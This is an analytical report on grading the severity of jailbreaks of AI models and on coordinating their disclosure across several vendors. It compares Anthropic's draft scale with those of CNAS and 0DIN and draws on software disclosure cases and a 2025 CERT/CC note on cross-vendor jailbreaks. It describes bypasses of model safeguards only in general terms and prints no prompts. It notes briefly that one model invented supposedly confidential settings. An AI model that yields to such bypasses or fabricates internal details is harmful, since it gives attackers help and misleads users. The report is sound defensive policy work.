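People could not agree on how many bypasses Fable 5 had. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, tried its catalogue of known bypasses on the model and had found 11 that worked by the time access ended, down from 91 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But when a researcher publicly claimed a bypass that week, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under that definition, only a fairly serious finding counts as a bypass.

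The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This assessment of the safeguards did not establish how serious the bypass had been.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic and the White House began discussing common benchmarks for future bypasses while the model was still offline, according to *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). Anthropic outlined a severity scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company that reported the Fable 5 bypass is helping to decide how to grade future bypasses.

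The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only bypasses that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the bypass on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work. If much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts, the score falls.
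- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping confidential, gets zero.

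The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's suggested reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need its own response, and a bypass that becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

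Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that one worked example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rates CJS-4. Another, a database attack taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

The ban on lowering a grade is useful when vendors grade their own models, but they can still give low scores to begin with. They have the most reason to do so on capability gain, because a zero there ends the process. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero on that axis. Officials who disputed those results would be no closer to agreement under the new scale, but they would know which axis the disagreement was about.

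Another drawback of adding the scores is that a public, effortless bypass that gives attackers a slight advantage could get the same total as a hard-to-find one that gives expert-level help. Capability gain overrides the other axes only when its score is zero.

A bypass scores zero on the discoverability axis if its finder keeps it secret, and full marks if the finder posts it online. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it would be a bad basis for payment, because finders who kept quiet would earn less than those who leaked. A bounty using the scale should ignore this axis or score every confidential report as if the technique were already public.

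Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run almost any code on affected systems, to show how grades change over time. It first imagines a bypass that allowed a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when, it assumes, no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, so the bypass gets a serious grade. Anthropic then imagines a bypass that allows a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the bypass rates CJS-0.

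IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives Log4Shell's CVSS score as 10, the maximum. The base score describes qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, while FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* puts things that change, such as the threat from attackers, in a separate group of metrics. Anthropic's CJS scale combines the two, so a CJS grade means little without a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison, especially if vendors grade the same bypass weeks apart.

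In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still called the scale an early draft, and no revised version seems to have appeared.

### Testing the scale on a transferable bypass

Anthropic's breadth axis measures the number of tasks, not vendors, so a bypass that works on one vendor's model gets the same score as an otherwise identical bypass that works on eight vendors' models.

Grading would be more consistent if the number of affected vendors were recorded beside the grade, not counted in it, and used to decide who needs to hear about the bypass. An attacker who can get exploit code from one model gains little by getting it from seven more. Wide reach does make the danger last longer, because someone banned by one vendor can move to another. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising the level is open-ended, so one grader could raise it for wide reach while another might not.

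A more serious problem is deciding what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's outline includes other, weaker AI models, but does not specify whether that means models as they normally behave or after a bypass. Suppose a bypass gets the same expert-level attack code from the models of three vendors, A, B and C, and nothing else can produce it. A's graders could argue that attackers can already get the code from B's and C's models, so the capability gain is zero, and file the report as informational. If B and C reasoned the same way, all three would dismiss a dangerous bypass because it worked on all their models.

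To avoid this, graders could measure capability gain against what attackers would still have if every affected vendor fixed the bypass. That baseline would include help that other models give without a bypass, and help from open-weight models whose refusals people have removed, because no vendor can withdraw those copies. It would exclude anything another hosted model provides only through the same bypass. Anthropic could still have used its comparison in the Fable 5 dispute, since it said the other models needed no bypass to find the flaws.

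The choice is harder when another hosted model gives the same help through a different, unfixed bypass. Attackers have that help today but may lose it soon if the vendor fixes the bypass. It is probably better to leave it out of the grade, because counting it would let one vendor's slow repairs lower the grades of other vendors' flaws.

The same bypass can also deserve different grades on different models, because a weak model can do less to help someone cause harm once its safeguards fail. A coordinator could grade the bypass separately for each model and use the highest grade to decide how urgently everyone should act. Otherwise, the vendor of a weak model might publish the bypass as soon as it had fixed its own model, while a stronger model was still exposed.

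### How CNAS and 0DIN grade bypasses

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is whether a bypass works for one prompt, for many prompts in one subject, or across several subjects. Depth is whether it lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

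None of Anthropic's axes corresponds to depth. Depth matters for cyberattacks, which often take many steps. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work. A scale that ignored depth might give both versions the same grade.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is a formula already in use. It gives each bypass a score from 0 to 10:

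Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the bypass defeats, and M is the share of tested models it defeats. S is the share of tested subjects for which it works, and Q is the average quality of the answers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a bypass works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 0.8, and scores 6.95. If the same bypass worked on only one vendor and one model, it would score about 5.05, nearly two points less.

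| | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cyberattacks | Any | Any, with standard tests on drugs, weapons and copyright |
| Value to an attacker | Gain over existing tools | Danger of the help, including whether it is already available | Quality of the answers |
| Range of uses | Number of offensive tasks | One prompt, one subject or several | Share of tested subjects |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | One axis | One axis | Does not count |
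| Reach across vendors | Does not count | Does not count, but graders would test other models | 25% of the score, plus 15% for the number of models |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | No combined score | Score from 0 to 10 |

Of the three systems, only 0DIN's gives credit for reaching more vendors, but its formula doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. One of its standard tests is whether a model will reproduce the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. A perfect copy would score as high for quality as a complete and accurate answer about a nerve agent. The formula also doesn't consider whether the information is freely available elsewhere. It is better suited to ranking techniques by how well they defeat safeguards than to deciding whether a government should worry.

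0DIN also uses test results to decide which submissions qualify for its bounty. An answer must score at least 70% on its weapons and drugs tests, or 80% on copyright. The bypass must also work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because 0DIN considers those too willing to break content policies.

### Whether graders would agree

Experience with CVSS suggests that a detailed scale does not guarantee agreement. Julia Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had before. Most nevertheless considered CVSS useful.

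Graders will probably disagree more about bypasses than about software flaws. A CVSS grader can often settle a question, such as whether an attacker needs a password, by reading the code. Someone grading capability gain must estimate how much an answer would help an expert and compare it with tools that improve every few months. Several people could independently grade the same sample bypasses to measure how much their grades differ, ideally before anyone attaches payments or legal duties to the scale.

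Consistent scores can also mislead people about what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that prioritizing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS with a decision framework for setting federal repair deadlines, because CVSS severity does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed.

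Similarly, customers can't judge from a single grade how worried to be about a bypass, because the danger depends on how they have deployed the model, and vendors may not know that for every customer. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. A grade is more useful for deciding how fast the vendors themselves should act.

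### Who should do the grading

Vendors currently grade most reports themselves. They know their models best and can check usage records for signs that attackers have found the same technique. But a high grade may require them to pay more and admit that their safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that vendors use unpublished criteria and that a flaw one developer rates in its top category might barely interest another. Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several vendors, has found that the vendors listen to its reports but dispute the severity. These disputes show why neither side should have the final word. They do not prove that vendors grade too low, because finders have their own reasons to exaggerate.

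Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A vendor could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This would work reasonably well for a bypass that affects one vendor, but a finder whose bypass affects eight might have to pursue eight appeals and could get eight different results.

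For the longer term, the two authors propose a third-party organisation that would grade every report against one standard. It could test a bypass on all the affected models and compare them with the same set of existing tools. It would need outside specialists to judge the most dangerous answers, and funding that did not depend on any one vendor's approval. Resilient Cyber would have an established industry body own the scale, preferably OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the reasoning is sound, because a scale controlled by the companies whose models it grades will have trouble earning outsiders' trust.

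CNAS would have two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), grade bypasses as part of a standing process for handling reports. They could draw on classified knowledge of what attackers can already do, which a private coordinator would lack. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, and its grade could decide whether a company may sell its product. One person familiar with the matter described the directive to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Chinese vendors might also be reluctant to send the NSA details of an unfixed weakness in their models.

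A coordinator is therefore the best choice to grade transferable bypasses, with government experts advising on capability gain and vendors free to challenge the evidence. Governments would still decide for themselves how to respond. CNAS lists several responses short of withdrawing a model, including fixing the individual bypass, correcting the wider safeguards and limiting access to users with verified identities. It also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their defences, which would protect them whichever vendor's model an attacker used.

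## How software vendors have handled flaws they share

A coordinator who has graded a transferable bypass must then get the report to every affected vendor and persuade them all to keep it private until the same date. Software companies have long experience of this because many products share code, protocols or chips. The fullest public guidance is FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, developed the guidelines with a US government agency because earlier standards mostly covered one finder reporting to one vendor.

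### The procedure for a shared flaw

The finder begins by working out whose products have the flaw. In FIRST's terms, an upstream vendor supplies a component, and downstream vendors build it into their own products. Peer vendors are at the same level of the supply chain, such as companies that implement the same technology independently. The upstream vendor can write one fix for a flaw in a shared component, which everyone else can adopt, but if the flaw is in a protocol or a common design, each peer usually has to write its own. A transferable bypass is mostly a problem among peers, since no company maintains a shared component where one change would fix every model.

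Finding all the affected vendors is difficult. Finders can't see every product that contains an open-source library, and some vendors don't keep track of the components they use. The httpoxy flaw was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated whether it affected similar software until an exploit turned up in real use in 2016. That investigation led to 14 separate flaw identifiers. FIRST recommends that a finder who knows of only one affected vendor also report to a coordinator, or that the vendor pass the report on.

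CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". FIRST sets no fixed order for telling people, but the work each group has to do suggests one. Vendors who must write a fix need to know first, followed by downstream vendors who must test and distribute it. Makers of detection tools can prepare meanwhile, and users usually hear last. If there are several coordinators, FIRST wants one to lead, because confusion among them can cause one to publish too early.

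The parties then negotiate a disclosure date. FIRST recommends a "reasonable embargo period" unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it, but it doesn't specify how many days are reasonable. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists common problems, including incompatible disclosure policies among vendors and a vendor receiving a second report of a flaw that is already under embargo. If a participant stops replying, CERT/CC advises assuming that their attention has shifted elsewhere and continuing to try to reach them.

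If a flaw becomes public before it is fixed, vendors should make the fix their top priority, ask the finder which details are public and publish an interim advisory. FIRST recommends offering users any available workaround, even one that makes the product work less well. A group that regularly shares information about flaws can expel a member that leaks it. Expulsion is a serious threat to a vendor that depends on the group's warnings, but it also leaves that vendor's users less protected.

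Vendors try to publish together because one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. When so many vendors are involved that the flaw might not stay secret, FIRST suggests a preliminary notice that gives the product, the worst possible effect and the date of the full advisory, without hinting at how the flaw works. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, published such a notice on 28 April 2016. It said it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, which gave users and downstream vendors five days to prepare.

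### Telling skill from luck

A disclosure can end well because everyone handled it competently or because no attacker happened to look in the right place. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a way to tell these apart over many cases. They reduce each disclosure to six events:

- the vendor learns of the flaw
- a fix is ready
- users have the fix
- the public learns of the flaw
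- an exploit becomes public
- someone observes attacks

Six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but most of these are impossible. A vendor can't prepare a fix before learning of the flaw, or deploy one before it is ready. Householder and Spring also assume that a public exploit immediately makes the flaw public, and that a vendor immediately learns of any flaw the public knows about. These rules leave 70 possible orders.

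Disclosure goes better when the fix is ready before the public learns of the flaw and before attacks begin. To estimate how often events would fall in a good order by chance, Householder and Spring assume that, at each step, every event that could happen next is equally likely. On that assumption, the public would learn of the flaw before anyone observes attacks 67% of the time, according to CERT/CC.

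The same assumption gives much lower odds of getting a fix out before the public learns of the flaw. While a flaw is secret, either the vendor takes its next step, the public learns of the flaw, or someone publishes an exploit, which also makes the flaw public. Attacks may occur too, but they don't change the odds among these three. The vendor therefore has a one-in-three chance of learning of the flaw before the public does. Each later step has the same chance of coming first, so the chance of having a fix ready before the public learns of the flaw is 1/9 (11%), and the chance of getting it to users by then is 1/27 (4%).

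Skill is then the improvement over chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

Skill = (observed rate − rate expected by chance) ÷ (1 − rate expected by chance)

A score of 0 means results no better than chance, and 1 means the good order occurs every time. Suppose a group of vendors has fixes ready before publication in 80% of cases. Its score is (0.80 − 0.11) ÷ 0.89, or about 0.78. If the public also learns of flaws before attacks begin in 80% of cases, that score is only about 0.40, because chance alone would produce this order in 67% of cases.

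The method's weak point is its assumption that all events are equally likely. In a survey cited by FIRST, 92% of about 400 researchers followed some form of coordinated disclosure, so vendors usually hear first because finders choose to tell them. A vendor could therefore score well because finders were considerate. The method also needs many cases, because nobody can separate skill from luck in a single disclosure.

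When vendors share a flaw, the three vendor events happen separately at each company, while the other three happen once for everybody. A vendor that publishes as soon as its own fix is out has a perfect record for that flaw, but it may ruin the other vendors' records. AI vendors have one advantage, since they can fix a hosted model for all its users before disclosing anything.

### Four well-known cases

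In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. Attackers could use it to send people to false sites. Vendors secretly developed patches and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference in early August, and asked other researchers not to speculate before then, to give network operators time to install the patches. But announcing that a serious flaw existed encouraged people to look for it. On 21 July a researcher publicly guessed how it worked, and a security firm that already knew the details accidentally published a blog post confirming it.

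Many DNS vendors adopted the main defence against a weakness they shared only after someone demonstrated a practical attack in 2008. Another vendor's DNS program had included that defence since 1999, and FIRST notes that people had explained its importance on public mailing lists. Telling other vendors about a weakness may not be enough if they think it is theoretical.

Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Google reported it on 1 April to the OpenSSL maintainers, who planned to disclose it on 9 April. Then a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently, and its report reached the maintainers through Finland's national cybersecurity agency. The maintainers disclosed it on 7 April instead, because two discoveries so close together suggested that others might know too. Google and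 the network company Cloudflare had already protected their own systems, but Amazon and Yahoo learned of the flaw when the public did.

KRACK was a weakness in the protocol that secures Wi-Fi connections. Its discoverer, Mathy Vanhoef, wrote in July 2017 to vendors whose products he had tested, and then realised how many others were affected. CERT/CC sent a broad notice on 28 August, and the flaw was made public on 16 October. The operating system OpenBSD released its fix in late August. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), a security blogger's history of failed embargoes, counts this as a broken embargo. That is a little harsh, because Vanhoef had reluctantly agreed to let OpenBSD patch quietly, and the public still learned of KRACK on the planned date. Vanhoef came to regret agreeing and said OpenBSD would be notified later in future.

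Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that let one program read another's data. A Google researcher reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but developers had to change the Linux operating system in public, and outsiders noticed that the work was unusually urgent. After the press reported on what the changes might be for, the companies published on 3 January.

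| Case | Vendors affected | Planned secrecy | Who was left out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Dozens of software and equipment makers | Details secret until August, about four weeks after the patches | Most researchers and network operators | Details leaked 13 days after the patches |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | One upstream project and a vast number of downstream products | Eight days from Google's report | Most companies using OpenSSL | Published two days early after a second discovery |
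| KRACK, 2017 | Most makers of Wi-Fi products | About three months from the first reports | For six weeks, vendors whose products Vanhoef had not tested | Published on the planned date, despite one early fix |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Three chip designers, then makers of operating systems and cloud services | Just over seven months | The US government, CERT/CC and many smaller cloud companies | Published six days early after outsiders noticed the fixes |

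Three of these four embargoes ended early, but this doesn't mean that most embargoes do. People remember these cases because the flaws were severe and, in part, because something went wrong. Disclosures that run to their planned date get little attention. So do those in which the finder tells one vendor and nobody checks the others, as happened with httpoxy for 15 years.

Outsiders can't always tell whether an embargo has failed. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes a Dell fix that linked to an AMD security bulletin, but the bulletin didn't mention the flaw. Dell might have published too soon or used the wrong identifier. The famous cases help show how embargoes fail, but to estimate how often they fail, researchers would need a coordinator's complete list of cases, including the uneventful ones.

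### One disclosure followed across an industry

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, kept an unusually full record of reporting one flaw to a whole industry. The flaw, which they called Trojan Source, lets an attacker use invisible formatting characters to make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the computer processes. It affected almost all programming languages and many of the tools and websites programmers use to write and share code.

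In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson describe contacting 19 companies and organisations, beginning on 25 July 2021. They set a 99-day embargo. Seven recipients took reports through an outsourced platform, six through their own web portals, four by encrypted email and two by ordinary email only. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch.

Boucher and Anderson brought in CERT/CC on 9 September, 46 days into the embargo, and it accepted the case that day. It gave vendors access to VINCE, a private board where they could all talk to each other. Thirteen participants joined, counting CERT/CC itself, and CERT/CC found three more vendors to notify. On 18 October Boucher and Anderson notified a mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, so some of these teams had two weeks to respond, while the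 first vendors contacted had 14. The embargo ended on schedule with a public notice by Boucher (2021), *Trojan Source Attacks*.

The embargo ended on schedule partly through luck. Boucher and Anderson searched public code on GitHub and found that two recipients had been experimenting openly with the technique before publication, but apparently nobody worked out what the experiments meant. In Householder and Spring's terms, the embargo would still count as a good result.

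Vendors disagreed about whose job it was to fix the flaw. The code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket changed their pages to expose the hidden characters. The makers of the programming language Rust changed its compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, to reject them. The Java team said the problem was one for code editors, not the language. The developers of LLVM, another compiler project, put the check for hidden characters in a separate tool because they were concerned about performance.

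Boucher and Anderson got the best response to reports that named specific products at risk. Recipients often closed a report at once if the flaw didn't fit a familiar category. They were more likely to read a report that had an official identifier. Affected suppliers normally issue these, so the researchers had none at first, but they eventually obtained two from MITRE, the organisation that issues identifiers when no one else will. A finder reporting a new kind of bypass could have similar trouble getting a vendor to take it seriously.

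Eleven of the 19 organizations that received reports of the flaw had bug bounties, and five of those paid. The payments averaged $2,246.40 and totaled about $11,200, for a flaw that affected nearly every programming language. Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) also compares companies with non-profits, firms that handled the reports themselves with firms that outsourced the work, and the response to this flaw with the response to a similar attack on machine-learning tools that process language.

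*Talking Trojan* (2022), a summary of that study on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, warns of a "potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives" between commercial bounties and platforms for coordinating many vendors. The incentives probably conflict because a bounty platform works for one customer at a time. It decides whether a report qualifies under that customer's rules, and the customer may require confidentiality, while a coordinator needs to get the same report to every affected vendor. The NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties create the same conflict.

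Nineteen recipients are too few to measure the effect of outsourcing precisely. If, hypothetically, five of the seven vendors using an outsourced platform had promised a patch, compared with four of the other twelve, a gap at least that favourable to outsourcing would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Companies that outsource may also differ from the others in size or products. The case is stronger evidence that incompatible reporting systems make work for the finder than that any one system leads to more fixes.

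### Fixes that give the flaw away

In these cases, one vendor most often exposes the others by publishing a fix too early, sometimes by accident. For example, Phoenix Technologies, which makes software that starts up computers, published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaw on 28 November 2023, eight days before the agreed date, and later removed the advisory.

Open-source projects have a harder problem because anyone can watch their code change. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious Linux flaw, later known as Dirty Frag. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) explains that Linux developers customarily make such a fix in public but tell only a closed group why it matters. On 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end, an outsider who had spotted the change published a working exploit. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, he had no inside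 knowledge and had followed a link to the fix, posted without comment by someone known for pointing out such changes.

AI vendors don't normally publish the code of their safeguards, so their fixes are less exposed. But an attacker can query a model before and after an update and see which requests it newly refuses. If a vendor's new classifier also blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic's did in June, ordinary users may notice the change too. These clues are vaguer than a line of changed code, especially when a vendor updates its safeguards often, and are most useful to someone who already suspects what the flaw is.

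AI tools have also made it easier to find the original flaw without waiting for a fix. The Linux Foundation and a wide range of companies recently launched Akrites, an effort to handle the growing number of flaws confidentially. Jonathan Corbet, a longtime Linux journalist, doubts that confidentiality makes sense for flaws found with language models, because other people can use the same models to find them. Corbet worries that secrecy would then only delay the fix.

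### Who hears early

Large companies heard early about Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre, while many smaller competitors did not. A reasonable argument for this is that telling one large cloud provider can protect millions of people, possibly more than telling a hundred small providers would, and adds only one company that might leak instead of a hundred.

Early notice of a flaw is a commercial advantage. A cloud company that can tell customers it is already protected looks better than a rival that learned of the flaw only when it became public. A reader commenting on LWN's *Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs* (2018) wondered why selective disclosure to major cloud providers did not violate antitrust law. FIRST acknowledges that a vendor may withhold information from its peers for competitive reasons.

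It would help to treat companies that have to write a fix differently from those that only want to protect themselves sooner. Companies writing a fix need early notice whatever their size, or some users will have no fix on publication day. For the others, a coordinator could publish the criteria for early notice in advance, such as how many people depend on the service. Smaller companies might still object, but they would know why they had to wait.

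### Vendors that do not answer

All 19 recipients of the Trojan Source report acknowledged it, but most were prominent organisations with an established way to receive reports. Studies of less prominent organisations found much lower response rates. Those studies mostly covered organisations that run vulnerable systems rather than software vendors, so the rates may not apply to AI companies.

*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2023) describes how public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, which were legally required to respond, handled the researchers' reports of an email flaw. Organisations with a disclosure policy handled the reports better than those without one, but half of the reports to organisations with a policy were still unanswered and unsolved after 90 days.

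*The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) reports that some services leaked personal data through links in text messages. The researchers could not reach 27 of the web domains concerned and got no response from another 132. One company had received so many fraudulent bug reports that it assumed theirs was also a scam. Another offered a detailed form for encrypted reports, but its encryption key had expired nearly three years earlier.

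A report may have no effect even if it arrives. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compares organisations that received reports with others that did not, a comparison missing from the famous cases. Its researchers examined 129 organisations from the outside and sent private reports covering 40 of them in March 2026. Eight months later, both groups had fixed the same share of their serious problems, about half. The comparison could hide some benefit if the researchers tended to write to organisations with harder problems. Even so, a coordinator should count a vendor as informed only once someone there has confirmed that they understand the report, not when the email is sent, and should keep asking about the fix.

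### When governments find out

Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team about Meltdown and Spectre until the flaws were public, seven months after Google reported them to Intel. By then, Intel had told several large customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the flaws. That made telling the government less urgent, but officials could have used the time to plan, because government networks also ran on the affected chips.

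Vendors may worry that if they tell a government about a flaw, an intelligence agency will exploit it before they can fix it, or a large bureaucracy will leak it. FIRST's definitions have no separate role for governments, so they don't specify when to tell one. A national agency can take part as a coordinator, as Finland's did with Heartbleed, or as a defender of its own systems. If one agency does both, vendors will want to know who else in government can read the report.

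*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes Europe's earlier disclosure rules as highly fragmented. The Act now requires manufacturers to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their products. This duty applies only when attacks are known, so it would not have required Intel to report Meltdown and Spectre any sooner.

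## Coordinating a report among AI vendors

Software coordinators have already handled transferable bypasses in much the same way as shared software flaws. In April 2025 CERT/CC published note VU#667211 on two bypasses that each worked on many AI services. Dave Kuszmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. The case is the closest precedent for a coordinated report among AI vendors, and it shows how far the software procedure applies and where it fits badly.

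### The 2025 CERT/CC case

Kuszmar's bypass worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta's. CERT/CC told most of the vendors privately in March and published on 25 April.

| Vendor | Date notified | Days before publication | Recorded status | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
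| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected by Kuszmar's bypass; unknown for Liddle's | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | No entry | None |

X had about a third as long to respond as the first five vendors. The note gives no reason for X's later notification, but the most likely one is that, as with KRACK, the full list of affected vendors became clear only after the first reports. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry of its own, so it is unclear whether anyone warned the company before publication.

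CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". It did not identify the vendors that had made changes or say how well the changes worked, and it printed a statement only from DeepSeek. Other vendors may have acted on the report too, since CERT/CC's vendor entries are evidently a poor guide to what vendors did. Three months earlier, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described another of Kuszmar's bypasses, which affected only OpenAI. CERT/CC reproduced the bypass itself, gave OpenAI 45 days and quoted a company spokesperson thanking the finder. OpenAI had mitigated the problem by then, but its entry in that note still has the status "unknown" and records no statement.

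DeepSeek accepted that someone had got past its restrictions, but called this a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It also said the model had invented the supposedly confidential internal settings in the example. So the note gives DeepSeek's status as "not affected" while listing its service among those affected. The status field comes from software, where a product either contains the faulty code or doesn't. For a bypass, it would be more useful to record whether the technique worked on a particular model version, on what date, and whether it still worked after the vendor's fix.

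The two bypasses also got no severity score or CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw, according to CERT/CC's data record. In its note, CERT/CC called each bypass low in severity but said the risk was higher because they affected so many services. Without a CVE number, they would have been missed by a company that tracks its suppliers' flaws that way. Trojan Source found that recipients were more likely to read a report with an official identifier, so the lack of one may also make vendors slower to respond.

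### A fix that may not have lasted

An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later brought Kuszmar's findings to a wider audience. According to AInauten's summary of the article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, his techniques worked on nearly all major language models, and he wants companies to slow deployment, be more open and fund large-scale safety research.

On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that a researcher working with CERT staff had described seven bypasses in July, two of which worked on Anthropic's Claude. The researcher is evidently Kuszmar, because the site links to the IEEE Spectrum article and the bypass at issue has the same name as his bypass in the 2025 note. He reported the two Claude bypasses to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he tried one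 again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says that even a basic blocklist would have stopped them, and that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

This is one finder's account of his own test, reported by a single news site, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. If he is right, the original fix may have been too narrow, or it may not have carried over to a later model. Anthropic might also have judged the answers harmless enough to allow, which would mean that he and Anthropic disagreed about what counts as a successful bypass.

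The label "resolved" is unreliable for a bypass unless it comes with a model version and a test date, because vendors replace their models every few months and protection that worked on one may not work on the next. A coordinator could keep the reported prompts in a private test set and run them against each new release. This would take little work once the coordinator had access to the models, and it would let the finder check on a fix without relying on the vendor to reply. These tests would not show whether a variant of a prompt worked, but the alleged failure at Anthropic involved no variant.

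### Writing to each vendor

The most obvious route is for the finder to contact each vendor separately. This needs no new institution and lets the finder decide what to tell each vendor. But the finder must work out which vendors are affected, find a contact address for each and deal with several sets of terms, some of which forbid telling other vendors about the bypass.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured part of this burden by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI vendors, government bodies, coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. Only three accept anonymous reports. The forms range from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A finder reporting to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bounty and CERT/CC would have to fill in 30 or 31 required fields in total.

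Longer forms can help the recipient. Vendors told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because local law may matter, where the user was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act. Of the 12 systems, only those of CERT/CC and Google include a question about this.

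Longpre and Appel had argued in 2025 for a standard flaw report and a coordination centre to distribute it. FLARE-AI, an open-source form released in July 2026, supplies the standard report. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

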